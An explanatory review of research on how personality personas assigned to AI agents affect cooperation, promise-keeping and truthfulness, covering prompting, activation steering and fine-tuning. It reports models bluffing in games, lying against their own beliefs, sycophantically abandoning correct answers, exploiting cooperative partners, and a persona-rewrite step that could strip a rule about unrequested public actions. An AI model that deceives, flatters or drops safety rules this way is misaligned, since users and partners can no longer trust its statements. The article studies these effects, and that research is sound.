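# Does assigning personality personas to AI agents change their safety-relevant behavior?

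## What does it mean to give an AI agent a personality?

In work on language models, a persona is a character, role or set of traits that someone assigns to a model. It can be one line ("You are a cautious accountant") or several pages of biography, values and habits of speech. Companies and hobbyists write personas mostly to change how a product sounds. Safety researchers want to know whether a persona also changes what a model does, for example whether it tells the truth, sticks to an agreement or helps with a harmful request.

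### Models, agents and the default assistant

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this stage, called pre-training, already teaches the model to simulate many characters, since predicting the next line of a novel or a forum argument requires some idea of who is speaking. In post-training, developers have the model write the Assistant's lines in dialogues with a user, reinforcing helpful and accurate responses and discouraging harmful ones. This produces the default assistant persona, the helpful character a model shows when nobody has assigned it another. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior this account explains. If it is roughly right, personas could matter for safety because developers apply most of their safety training to one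 character, while the model can still play others.

An agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over several steps. Software around the model gives it a goal, runs each action the model writes (a web search, a file edit, a payment), adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. OpenAI's "dots" are a current consumer example. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a user gives the dot a goal, and the dot keeps working between conversations, using its own computer and the apps the user has connected. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an example in which a dot notices that a recently bought television has dropped in price, checks the store's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

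Most personas are written in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's messages. In an agent, those instructions usually remain in the model's context at every step, so a sentence about character written to set a tone is still present when the model decides whether to send an email or delete a file.

### Why people assign personas

The most visible personas are presets. ChatGPT users can change the default style to Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical, and OpenAI tells them that this affects style and tone but not the safety rules. Businesses also write their own personas. *Shaping your agent's personality*, OpenAI's guide for developers, offers a formal prompt for legal and finance work and a terse one for background coding agents. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including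 tutoring bots, game characters, companion robots and customer service. Social scientists assign personas so that models can stand in for people, as when Park and colleagues populated a simulated town with 25 agents in 2023. Developers who split a job among several agents often give each one a role, such as planner or critic, partly to avoid getting the same suggestion from all of them.

Some agent software comes with a personality file. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents on one's own machine, keeps an agent's configuration in a folder of text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes one of these files, SOUL.md, as holding personality, values and communication style. The agent reads it at the start of every session. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* advises owners to put voice, stance and style in SOUL.md and operating rules in a separate file, AGENTS.md.

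Style and conduct are less clearly separated in the prompts themselves. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default text of the file, includes an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for, which is a rule of conduct. The guide also supplies a prompt that has the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md, and one step is to delete every rule that could appear in an employee handbook. That step could remove the rule about public actions, since a handbook could easily include it. OpenAI's sample "fact-based" personality likewise includes a ban on inventing facts and sources. Vendors who describe personality as a matter of tone are therefore stating their intent, and only experiments can show whether a personality prompt affects tone alone.

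### Four ways to condition a model

Persona conditioning is any method of giving a model a persona. The methods differ in how deep into the model they reach.

A prompt is the shallowest way to give an agent a personality. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) uses "You are" followed by a description of the persona. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses a personality description of about 50 words as the system message. Anyone who can write a prompt can do this, and removing the text removes the persona.

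The next method, called few-shot prompting, adds example dialogues. The model sees how the character behaves and continues in the same way. The first rudimentary assistants worked like this. Marks and colleagues recall that in 2021 Askell and colleagues turned a model into a helpful assistant by first showing it fourteen conversations in which the Assistant was helpful. *Persona Non Grata* uses five harmless dialogues that display the relevant trait.

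Activation steering leaves the prompt alone and works on the model's internals. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts, one high in a trait and one low, and take the average difference between the two sets of activations at some layer. That difference is a direction, $v$, which they scale to length one and then add back while the model writes:

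$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the ordinary activation at that layer, $\hat{v}$ is the scaled direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Persona Non Grata* builds each direction from 200 such pairs and sets $\alpha$ to 1 in its main tests. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged but requires access to its internals, so outsiders can use it only on models whose weights are public.

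Further training can also give a model a persona, by changing the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the persona speaking. In preference training, they show it pairs of answers, one in character and one out, and train it to prefer the first. The persona then persists without a prompt, and it can also spread further than the developers intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes this happening with a ChatGPT preset named "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for a playful and unapologetically nerdy mentor. The reward signal for that preset happened to favor metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. As training went on, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, although the developers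 had applied the reward only with the prompt. The goblin metaphors were harmless, but a tendency to flatter or to cut corners could presumably spread in the same way.

Deeper methods do not always have stronger effects. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared all four methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with target emotions such as anger and joy. They had the model write open-ended texts and asked another model which emotion each text expressed. Strongly worded instructions produced the target emotion in 77.5% of cases, and adding examples raised this to 87.3%. The best supervised fine-tuning reached 73.5%. Steering reached as much as 92.4%, but at that strength fluency dropped from 5.0 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. These results are for passing emotions, and stable traits may behave differently.

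### The vocabulary of personality

Whoever writes a persona needs words for it, and most writers borrow them from one of a few typologies.

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into 16 types by four either-or preferences: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Each type has a four-letter name. INTJ, for example, stands for introverted, intuitive, thinking and judging. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave their OpenClaw agents MBTI labels because readers know the labels, and used the Big Five for the statistics.

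The Big Five are personality traits, each measured on a continuous scale. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers order and dutifulness, extraversion covers sociability and energy, agreeableness covers cooperation and altruism, and neuroticism covers anxiety and emotional instability. Psychologists identified them by collecting the adjectives people use to describe one another and looking for those that tended to describe the same people.

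HEXACO adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, which researchers found when they repeated the adjective studies in other languages. The trait ranges from greedy and self-important at the low end to sincere, fair and modest at the high end.

The Dark Triad is a group of three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (cold, strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). A common questionnaire, the Short Dark Triad, measures each trait with nine items.

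### One persona prompt, word by word

The best-known method for turning a trait into a prompt comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues' *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They took a published list of adjectives that mark the high and low ends of the Big Five traits and expanded it to 104. For example, "silent" marks low extraversion and "talkative" marks high extraversion. They put an intensity word before each adjective and varied it from "a bit" to "extremely", which let them ask for any of nine levels of a trait.

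Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, applied the method to safety tests. Their prompt for low conscientiousness tells the model to answer in a way that matches a description, which begins "I'm extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy" and continues with six more adjectives in the same form. The task follows, and may be a question about chemistry, a moral judgment or an item from a personality questionnaire. Nothing else changes, so the experimenters can compare the answers with those the same model gives without the description.

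Fitz and colleagues used only the prompt's top intensity, to get the strongest response, so their low-conscientiousness persona is exaggerated and few developers would deploy it. Some of the prompt's adjectives are also close to instructions. If a model is described as "careless" and then makes careless mistakes, it may be showing the influence of a trait or simply doing what it was told.

### What counts as safety-relevant behavior

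The experiments look at six kinds of outcome.

| Outcome | What the experimenter counts |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Correct answers, especially where a popular falsehood competes with the truth |
| Promise-keeping | How often an agent does what it told another party it would do |
| Cooperation | How often an agent picks the option that helps a partner or group at some cost to itself |
| Risk-taking | How large a chance of loss an agent accepts for a bigger possible gain |
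| Harmful action with tools | Damaging steps that an agent carries out, such as leaking data or deleting files |
| Refusal | Harmful requests that a model declines |

Truthfulness also involves avoiding sycophancy, which means giving up a correct or considered answer in order to agree with the user. Fitz and colleagues measure sycophancy by asking a factual question, disputing the model's answer whether or not it is correct, and counting how often the model changes its mind. For refusal, many papers report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a response judged unsafe. This rate needs to be paired with a second measure, because a model that refused every request would score perfectly but be useless.

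Some popular benchmarks measure behavior only indirectly. WMDP, which Fitz and colleagues also use, is a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, including knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. If a persona lowers a model's score on it, the model may have become less dangerous or just worse at taking tests.

### Persona, user and default character

The prompt "You are a nurse" assigns a persona to the model, while "I am a nurse" identifies the user. A model may well respond to the second prompt with more clinical detail because it is talking to a professional, but its own character stays the same. OpenClaw stores the two descriptions in separate files, SOUL.md for the agent and USER.md for its owner. If a prompt changes both at once, researchers cannot tell which change affected the model's behavior.

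The third thing to keep separate is the default assistant persona, which is easy to mistake for the absence of a persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate this persona in the activations of three open models. They gave each model system prompts for 275 roles, such as editor, jester and hive, asked every role the same 240 questions, and averaged the activations behind each role's answers. They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was just 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On the other main directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

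So a model without an assigned persona already has a particular position among the possible personas, and that position varies by model. The traits closest to the default included calm and methodical for Google's Gemma, pensive and educational for Alibaba's Qwen, and patient and diplomatic for Meta's Llama. The same persona prompt can therefore shift two models by different amounts.

A model can also move away from its default character during a conversation when nobody has assigned it another, which Lu and colleagues call "persona drift". Emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own workings caused drift most reliably, while coding and how-to requests kept the model close to its default. If an agent behaves oddly at the end of a long session, the cause may be drift rather than its persona prompt.

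### What a sound experiment needs

Measuring a persona's effect requires a no-persona baseline, in which the same model does the same task for the same number of steps without being told anything about its character. Without that baseline, if an agent with a disagreeable persona breaks half of its promises, a team can't tell whether it would have broken as many anyway. A system prompt might itself change behavior, so Lu and colleagues sampled default behavior once with no system prompt and four more times with bland ones such as "Respond as yourself".

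Any extra text can shift a model's behavior, whatever trait the text names. A neutral-persona control accounts for this by adding a description or examples of the same length and format that carry no trait. *Persona Non Grata* reports such a check for example dialogues. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to 3.3% of harmful requests with no additions, and to 2.8% after five neutral dialogues without a persona. *Persona Non Grata* concludes that harmless examples lower risk by themselves. Half a percentage point is weak evidence for that, but the control is the right one, because without it any such reduction would be attributed to the persona.

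A persona with average traits is a poor neutral control. Fitz and colleagues tested a "medium" setting, in which they told the model to be neither high nor low on a trait. They point out that this instruction shifts the model from its baseline, because models already score well away from the midpoint after post-training.

The model may also fail to adopt the persona. Researchers test for this with a manipulation check, usually a personality questionnaire given after the persona prompt. Fitz and colleagues used the IPIP-NEO, which has 300 items such as "I get chores done right away", and found that their low, medium and high prompts moved scores toward 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale. Serapio-García and colleagues also found that scores followed the prompted trait level in eleven of the twelve models they tested with single-trait prompts. The check is weaker evidence when the prompt and questionnaire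 use similar vocabulary, because a model that has just read "extremely lazy" can reject the item about chores simply by understanding the words.

A questionnaire yields a self-report, which is a model's answers about itself, and these can differ from what the model does. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still "behave aggressively when carrying out real-world tasks with the same prompts". A model can also express an emotion without reporting it. In one of the steering set-ups that Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried, the model's open-ended writing expressed the target emotion 72.7% of the time, but the model picked that emotion from a list as its own in only 1.7% of trials. Any claim about safety therefore needs a measure of behavior, such as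 promises broken, money staked or files deleted.

An experiment that uses only one wording for a trait cannot separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the wording. Fitz and colleagues concede that they used a single style of prompt and that small changes in phrasing can have large effects. When Serapio-García and colleagues measured models' personalities, they combined 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale into 1,250 versions of each test. Studies of behavior seldom test nearly as many variations.

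A result from one model may not hold for others, so a sound experiment uses several. Even the manipulation check, which tests whether the assigned personality took effect, can work on one model and fail on another. Serapio-García and colleagues gave two different Big Five questionnaires to Llama 2 70B before post-training and to its chat version. The correlation between the two questionnaires' scores was 0.00 before post-training and 0.82 for the chat version.

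These conditions are hardest to meet outside the laboratory. Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tried to vary one thing at a time. They changed the personality file for four agents, the underlying model for four, and the operating rules for four, and left one control agent on default settings. The design was careful for a live platform, but the recurring instruction that woke the control agent told it to engage according to its SOUL.md personality, while the agents in the model comparison were told only to engage with the platform. Those four agents therefore differed from the control in the wording of their instructions as well as in their model.

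## Do personas change whether agents cooperate and keep their word?

Controlled comparisons are easier to set up in a game, where the rules fix the payoff for every choice. Researchers can count selfish and generous moves without asking another model to judge them, and can replay the same game hundreds of times while changing only the persona. Most studies of personas and cooperation use the prisoner's dilemma or a similar game.

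### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The usual scoring, with the agent's points first, is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 / 3 | 0 / 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

A player earns more in any single round by defecting, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In the repeated version, the same players meet for several rounds and remember what happened, so each can reward cooperation and punish defection. One well-known strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

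An unconditional cooperator paired with a constant defector earns nothing in any round while the defector earns 5, so ten rounds end 0 to 50. Other pairings give these totals:

| Agent's strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 to 30 | 0 to 50 |
| Tit for tat | 30 to 30 | 9 to 14 |
| Always defect | 50 to 0 | 10 to 10 |

An agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit for tat behave identically until their partner defects. A persona that makes an agent more cooperative therefore doesn't necessarily make it safer. For example, a company's purchasing agent might deal more fairly with honest sellers but also lose the company's money to dishonest ones.

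### Which personas cooperate more

In *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, Besta, Chandran and colleagues (2025) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to take on each of the 16 MBTI types. They had first used a questionnaire to check, on a smaller model, that such prompts take effect. In every round, each agent wrote one message without seeing the other's, read the message it received, and then chose its move. Agents did not know their partner's type, and the software presented the partner's messages as coming from a human. The instructions stated that the goal was winning the most points, not fairness or cooperation.

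Agents with a Thinking type, which favors logic, defected in roughly 90% of rounds, while agents with a Feeling type, which favors empathy and personal values, defected in about 50%. This is a large difference, given that only the persona text changed. Besta and colleagues conclude that Thinking agents suit competitive settings where an agent must maximize its own payoff, but that payoff depends on the agent's partner. If both players chose independently at these rates, a Thinking agent would earn about 2.9 points a round with a Feeling partner but only about 1.3 with another Thinking agent. Two Feeling agents would earn about 2.3 each.

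Besta and colleagues also describe Thinking agents as steadier planners because they switched moves less often (7% of the time, against 16% for Feeling agents). But an agent that nearly always defects will rarely switch. Moves drawn at random at the reported defection rates would switch 18% of the time for Thinking agents and 50% for Feeling agents. Both groups switched much less often than that, and relative to chance the Feeling agents were no less steady than the Thinking agents. The Feeling agents' 50% defection rate may well be an average of some games with near-constant cooperation and others with near-constant defection.

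MBTI types change several things at once, whereas Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) changed one Big Five trait at a time in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*. They first gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a 44-item personality questionnaire twenty times each and averaged the answers. They then put the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, in the prompt and replaced a single score with 1 or 5. Each version played 100 ten-round games against each of five simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that plays at random, tit for tat, and "grim trigger", which cooperates until its opponent first defects and then always defects.

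Agreeableness affected cooperation most in all three models. With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any of the five opponents, and GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less with all of them. The other four traits had smaller effects, often only against certain opponents.

Sakai and colleagues write that the models showed no clearly exploitative behavior, even with manipulated personalities. That is hard to reconcile with their own result, since an agent that never cooperates with an unconditional cooperator takes all 50 points. They also argue that the models were doing more than matching the word "agreeableness" to cooperative moves, because the moves depended on the opponent. This is a fair reading of most conditions, but at an agreeableness of 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 made the same move against every opponent, as simple matching would produce.

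Agreeableness also correlates with cooperation when many agents interact. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), 100 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a two-dimensional plane for 500 steps and played a prisoner's dilemma with whoever was nearby. Each agent had its own randomly drawn Big Five scores. When agents could recall their last encounter with each neighbor, agreeableness correlated with cooperation at $r = 0.55$, which accounts for roughly 30% of the variance in cooperation between agents in the same population. Neuroticism correlated weakly and negatively, at $r = -0.23$, which accounts for about 5%.

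### What an agreeable agent gives away

In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) mainly studied what happens to a cooperative agent when its partner does not cooperate. They applied activation steering to Mistral-Nemo, an open 12-billion-parameter model, and built each steering direction from prompts that gave the model's personality as 100% or 0% of a trait. Scores were in years of prison, so lower was better: 1 year each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone cooperator, whose partner went free.

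Steering toward agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness brought the median rate of unprovoked defection down to zero. Agreeableness also had the largest effect on how the agent treated partners who defected:

| Measure | What it counts | Unsteered median | Steered toward agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | Cooperation with a partner that always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Forgiveness | Cooperation after a random player defects and then cooperates again | 0.00 | 0.75 |
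| Retaliation | Defection after a random player defects | 1.00 | 0.25 |

An agent that cooperates 44% of the time with a constant defector would serve about 39 years over ten rounds, instead of the 30 it would serve by always defecting, while the defector's sentence would fall from 30 years to about 17. Forgiveness is harder to judge. It can restore cooperation after a single mistake, but the opponent in this test played at random, so forgiving it did not lead to better treatment afterwards.

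When Ong and colleagues steered both players toward agreeableness, the pair served 60% fewer years than an unsteered pair. This is close to the best possible improvement, since going from constant mutual defection to constant mutual cooperation would cut the total by two thirds, from 60 years to 20. Across all pairings, though, players steered toward agreeableness or conscientiousness consistently served the longest individual sentences. Agreeableness therefore helps when both players have it, but hurts a player whose partner doesn't.

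Newer models may be better at limiting that loss. Sakai and colleagues compared games without any personality information with games in which the prompt contained the model's own questionnaire scores, including an agreeableness of about 4.3. The scores made GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperate more with the constant defector and the random player, and their earnings fell. Without the scores, GPT-5 often cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when the partner could no longer punish it. With the scores, its cooperation with the always-cooperating program, tit for tat and grim trigger approached 100%, but its cooperation with the constant defector barely increased.

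GPT-5 behaved roughly as a user would want an agent representing them to behave. Sakai and colleagues interpret this pattern as a trend across model generations, but their evidence comes from three models from one company, and they ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting. The numerical prompt also applies milder pressure than steering, so it is unclear whether a newer model would stay as careful with a strong agreeableness vector added to its activations.

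### Do personas make agents keep their promises?

Besta and colleagues let agents promise one move and make another, and they define honesty as the share of rounds in which an agent's move matches the one it announced. Averaged over several games, introverted agents scored about 0.54 and extraverted agents about 0.33. Judging types, which prefer structure and settled plans, were somewhat more honest than Perceiving types. Besta and colleagues suggest using such personas where trust is important, such as in healthcare and safety-critical decisions.

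The honesty score mixes two things, however. It can be written as

$$H = P(\text{say C, play C}) + P(\text{say D, play D})$$

where C is cooperation and D is defection. An agent that promises cooperation in every round never contributes to the second term, so its honesty is simply its cooperation rate. If all agents made that promise, Thinking agents would score about 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma and Feeling agents about 0.50, even if neither group gave any weight to promises. A ruthless agent that announced every defection in advance would get a perfect score of 1.

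The actual agents probably did not always promise to cooperate. Besta and colleagues found smaller and less consistent honesty gaps between Thinking and Feeling agents than between introverts and extraverts. If every agent had always promised to cooperate, the Thinking–Feeling gap in the prisoner's dilemma would have been about 0.40, which suggests that Thinking agents openly announced a good share of their defections. The single combined honesty rate doesn't show whether introverts kept more of their promises to cooperate than extraverts did or were more willing to admit that they were about to defect.

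An agent that chose every move by coin toss would score about 0.5, so the introverts' 0.54 does not indicate much honesty. The score can also penalize good behavior. Another game in the study pays each player 2 points if both choose A, 1 point if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If an agent announces B, reads that its partner has announced A, and switches to A, it helps them both, but the score counts the switch as dishonest.

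Ong and colleagues measured how often the agent lied, which is nearly the same measure in reverse. In their version, the partner announced a move first, the steered agent then announced its own, and the partner could change its move in response. The unsteered model lied in a median of 70% of rounds. In one sample response, it announced cooperation as a bluff to get the partner to cooperate while it defected. Steering toward agreeableness cut lying to 0% with an altruistic partner and 10% with a selfish one. Steering toward conscientiousness cut it to 10% and 20%, respectively.

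These drops are far larger than the gap between introverts and extraverts, but they have the same ambiguity, because an agent that plans to cooperate has little reason to announce anything else. The sample responses suggest a difference between the two traits. The agreeable agent justifies cooperating by its belief in kindness and trust, while the conscientious agent refers to its own promise: "As I have announced, I will indeed cooperate in the next round." This is a single example, and a model's stated reason need not be what produced its choice. The model also wrote its announcement and its move in the same response, so nothing could happen in between.

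A better test of promise-keeping would measure how often agents defect after promising to cooperate, and would leave time for a temptation to arise after the promise. Neither study did both, so the evidence that personas change whether agents cooperate is much stronger than the evidence that they change whether agents keep promises.

### How much of the behavior is already in the persona?

Besta and colleagues print the long type profiles they wrote, so readers can check how closely they resemble instructions. The ESFJ, ISFJ and ENFJ profiles all describe a character who often puts other people's needs before their own. No Thinking profile includes this, and several emphasize efficiency and objective decisions. Combined with an instruction to win the most points, the Thinking profiles point quite directly toward defection. The game prompt also includes an instruction to choose a move according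 to the agent's description and personality.

The wording explains the honesty results less well. Four of the eight introverted profiles (ISTJ, ISFJ, INTJ and INTP) describe the character as honest or as valuing honesty, but so do three of the eight extraverted ones (ESTJ, ESTP and ENTJ). The word "persuasive" separates the groups better, because five extraverted profiles use it to describe the character and no introverted profile does. A model told that it is persuasive might use its message to influence its partner, which would lower its honesty score without any general link between extraversion and lying. This is only a guess, because Besta and colleagues also wrote shorter prompts that name the type or give a brief tag, and they do not make clear which style they used in the games.

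*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) uses even more explicit personas. Split or Steal has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, with "split" for cooperating and "steal" for defecting. The twenty characters include a history student who refuses to take advantage of anyone even if he loses by it, a teacher for whom keeping her word matters most, and an engineering student who does whatever benefits him without remorse. If the teacher promises to split and then does, that is mostly evidence that the model can follow a character sketch.

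The numerical prompts that Sakai and colleagues used contain no such sentences, yet a low agreeableness score had the most extreme effect. The trait's name may be enough to indicate how to play if the model has learned that agreeableness includes cooperation. The same applies to Ong and colleagues' steering directions, which they built from prompts containing the trait names.

The reason a disagreeable persona defects may not matter to someone deploying an agent, since the partner loses the points either way, but it matters more for predicting how the agent will behave in other situations. If agreeableness works like a general disposition, it should also affect conduct outside its definition. If it works like a short instruction to be cooperative, it may have little effect outside situations that look like cooperation. Games of this kind can't distinguish between the two.

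### Adding a persona at all

All three models cooperated more when Sakai and colleagues gave each model its own scores. Because those descriptions were accurate, the result suggests that a persona can change behavior without changing the model's traits. Putting personality in the prompt apparently made it more salient, and these models' scores are those of an unusually agreeable person. They scored 4.24 to 4.27 for agreeableness on the five-point scale, against 3.66 in the study's human comparison sample.

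Hishiki and colleagues found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. They ran their simulation with and without the personality section of the prompt, for several memory lengths. The table shows the share of cooperative moves.

| Past encounters remembered per neighbor | With assigned personalities | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

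In their explanation, some agents in a mixed population are inclined to defect, other agents remember being exploited, and distrust spreads. The agents' written reasoning is consistent with this, since agents with longer memories refer more to past defections.

Another possible explanation is that average traits are not neutral for a model, as Fitz and colleagues pointed out about their "medium" setting. Hishiki and colleagues drew trait scores around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the agreeableness that Sakai and colleagues measured in GPT models would be about 0.8. If Gemini's default is similar, assigning personalities made the typical agent considerably less agreeable. Hishiki and colleagues did not test a population of identical agents, all with scores of 0.5, which would separate this effect from the effect of mixing personalities.

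Developers who give a group of agents realistic, varied human personalities could get much less cooperation than the same model shows by default. Memory matters as much as personality. Letting agents with assigned personalities remember three past encounters instead of none lowered cooperation from 0.90 to 0.08, and most real agents remember many more.

### Persona effects and differences between models

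Agreeableness is linked to cooperation in prompted GPT models, a steered Mistral model and a crowd of Gemini agents. Besta and colleagues' Feeling types, with their concern for other people, fit the same pattern. The risk of exploitation also appears in Mistral-Nemo and the two older GPT models, but it was much weaker in GPT-5.

Other traits have less consistent effects. Conscientiousness made Mistral-Nemo more cooperative, but setting it to 5 made GPT-4o cooperate less with a constant defector. Extraversion was associated with lower honesty in Besta and colleagues' games, yet raising it made GPT-4o more generous to the constant defector. Someone choosing a persona to make an agent more cooperative has good evidence for only one of the five traits.

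Models also cooperate at very different rates without personas. In Ong and colleagues' preliminary games, the median cooperation rate was 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.10 for Gemma 2 9B. This 0.60 gap is larger than the gap of about 0.40 between Besta and colleagues' Thinking and Feeling agents, although the games were not identical.

A model's default behavior can also hide most of a persona's effect. In Leon and colleagues' study, four small open models played the twenty characters against a partner running on GPT-4.1 mini, in 160 Portuguese-language sessions of 15 rounds each. Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 cooperated almost uniformly, even though their characters included a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit. The two Gemma models varied their play much more.

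Prosocial and dutiful characters cooperated most reliably in that study. The most exploitative group, which Leon and colleagues call "Analytical", had only two characters, a detached thinker and a gambler. The 160 sessions amount to one per combination of character, model and temperature (a setting for how random the output is), so results for individual characters are fragile. Every agent had a persona, and Leon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate persona effects from model defaults. The agents' partner had no fixed strategy, and its friendliness may have encouraged all of them to split.

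The most direct comparison of the two influences uses a different game, the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models play both roles with 40 euros at stake. Proposers chose between an equal split and keeping 32 euros for themselves, and responders always faced the unequal offer. The personas had five levels of a "dark factor", a single measure of the selfishness common to antisocial traits. The lowest level described someone who puts fairness before personal gain, and the highest described someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests.

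Fair offers fell from 91% at the lowest level to 17% at the highest. Responders' acceptance rates rose and fell without a steady trend, and averaged about 80%. Ferraz and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in choices came from each source:

| Source of variation | Proposers | Responders |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 37.1% | 4.0% |
| Model | 23.1% | 42.0% |
| Particular combination of persona and model | 22.1% | 26.0% |

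In the same game, personas therefore mattered more than models for proposers and far less than models for responders. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that a persona has more influence when a choice is open to interpretation, like the proposer's, than when the payoffs are plain, like the responder's 8 euros or nothing. The exact shares depend on the design, because the five persona levels ran from fair-minded to ruthless and milder personas would presumably account for less. All 17 models were small, with at most 20 billion parameters, although in a brief test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 made choices that were even closer to all-or-nothing.

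About a quarter of the variation came from the same persona affecting different models differently, so a persona that makes one model a fair negotiator needs retesting when the model changes. Reading the agent's explanations would not be an adequate test, because as the personas became more selfish, responders wrote less about fairness and more about gain, but their decisions to accept or reject barely changed.

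## Do personas change how truthful a model is?

In the games above, an agent could earn points by announcing one move and playing another. Most tests of truthfulness offer no such reward; a researcher asks a question with a known answer and checks the reply. If a persona changes the score, the persona may have changed any of several things that people call honesty.

### Accuracy, steadiness, confidence and lying

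Accuracy is hardest to maintain on questions that invite a false belief. TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot. Many people say arthritis, but nothing in particular happens. A model can also answer correctly, then sycophantically abandon its answer when the user objects. Its stated confidence may also not match its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct.

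A model can do badly on all of these without lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's own belief, with the intent that the listener accept it. They first give a model a task that pressures it to say something false, such as writing a press statement. They then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what the model believes, and compare that belief with the original statement. GPT-4o contradicted its own belief in 44.5% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

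Ren and colleagues argue that truthfulness benchmarks mostly measure accuracy. So if a persona lowers a model's TruthfulQA score, the model's answers have become less accurate, but we would need further evidence to show that the model is trying to mislead anyone.

### Adjective prompts on five models

Fitz and colleagues gave their adjective prompts to GPT-4.1 (which their discussion calls GPT-4), two sizes of Meta's Llama-3, Llama-4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. They set each Big Five trait separately to low, medium and high, and added three personas that combined traits. One had all five traits at medium. The other two combined low agreeableness and low conscientiousness with either high neuroticism or high extraversion, and were meant to bring out the Dark Triad.

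Fitz and colleagues tested each version of each model on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge, the sycophancy test, and ETHICS, which has five sets of questions on moral judgment. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to see whether a persona affected general knowledge. The table shows TruthfulQA scores without a persona, followed by the change in percentage points under four of the personas.

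| Model | No persona | High extraversion | Low conscientiousness | Low agreeableness | All medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2% | −4.6 | −38.8 | −2.7 | +3.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.5% | −9.4 | −28.2 | −14.3 | +7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | −3.1 | +1.0 | −1.9 | +12.1 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 77.2% | −6.8 | −12.2 | −2.7 | +4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.1% | −4.4 | −5.2 | −3.1 | +1.9 |

High extraversion lowered the truthfulness score in every model. Fitz and colleagues highlight three models that lost 4.6 to 9.4 points. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell less in most models, and GPT-4.1 lost only 0.1 points.

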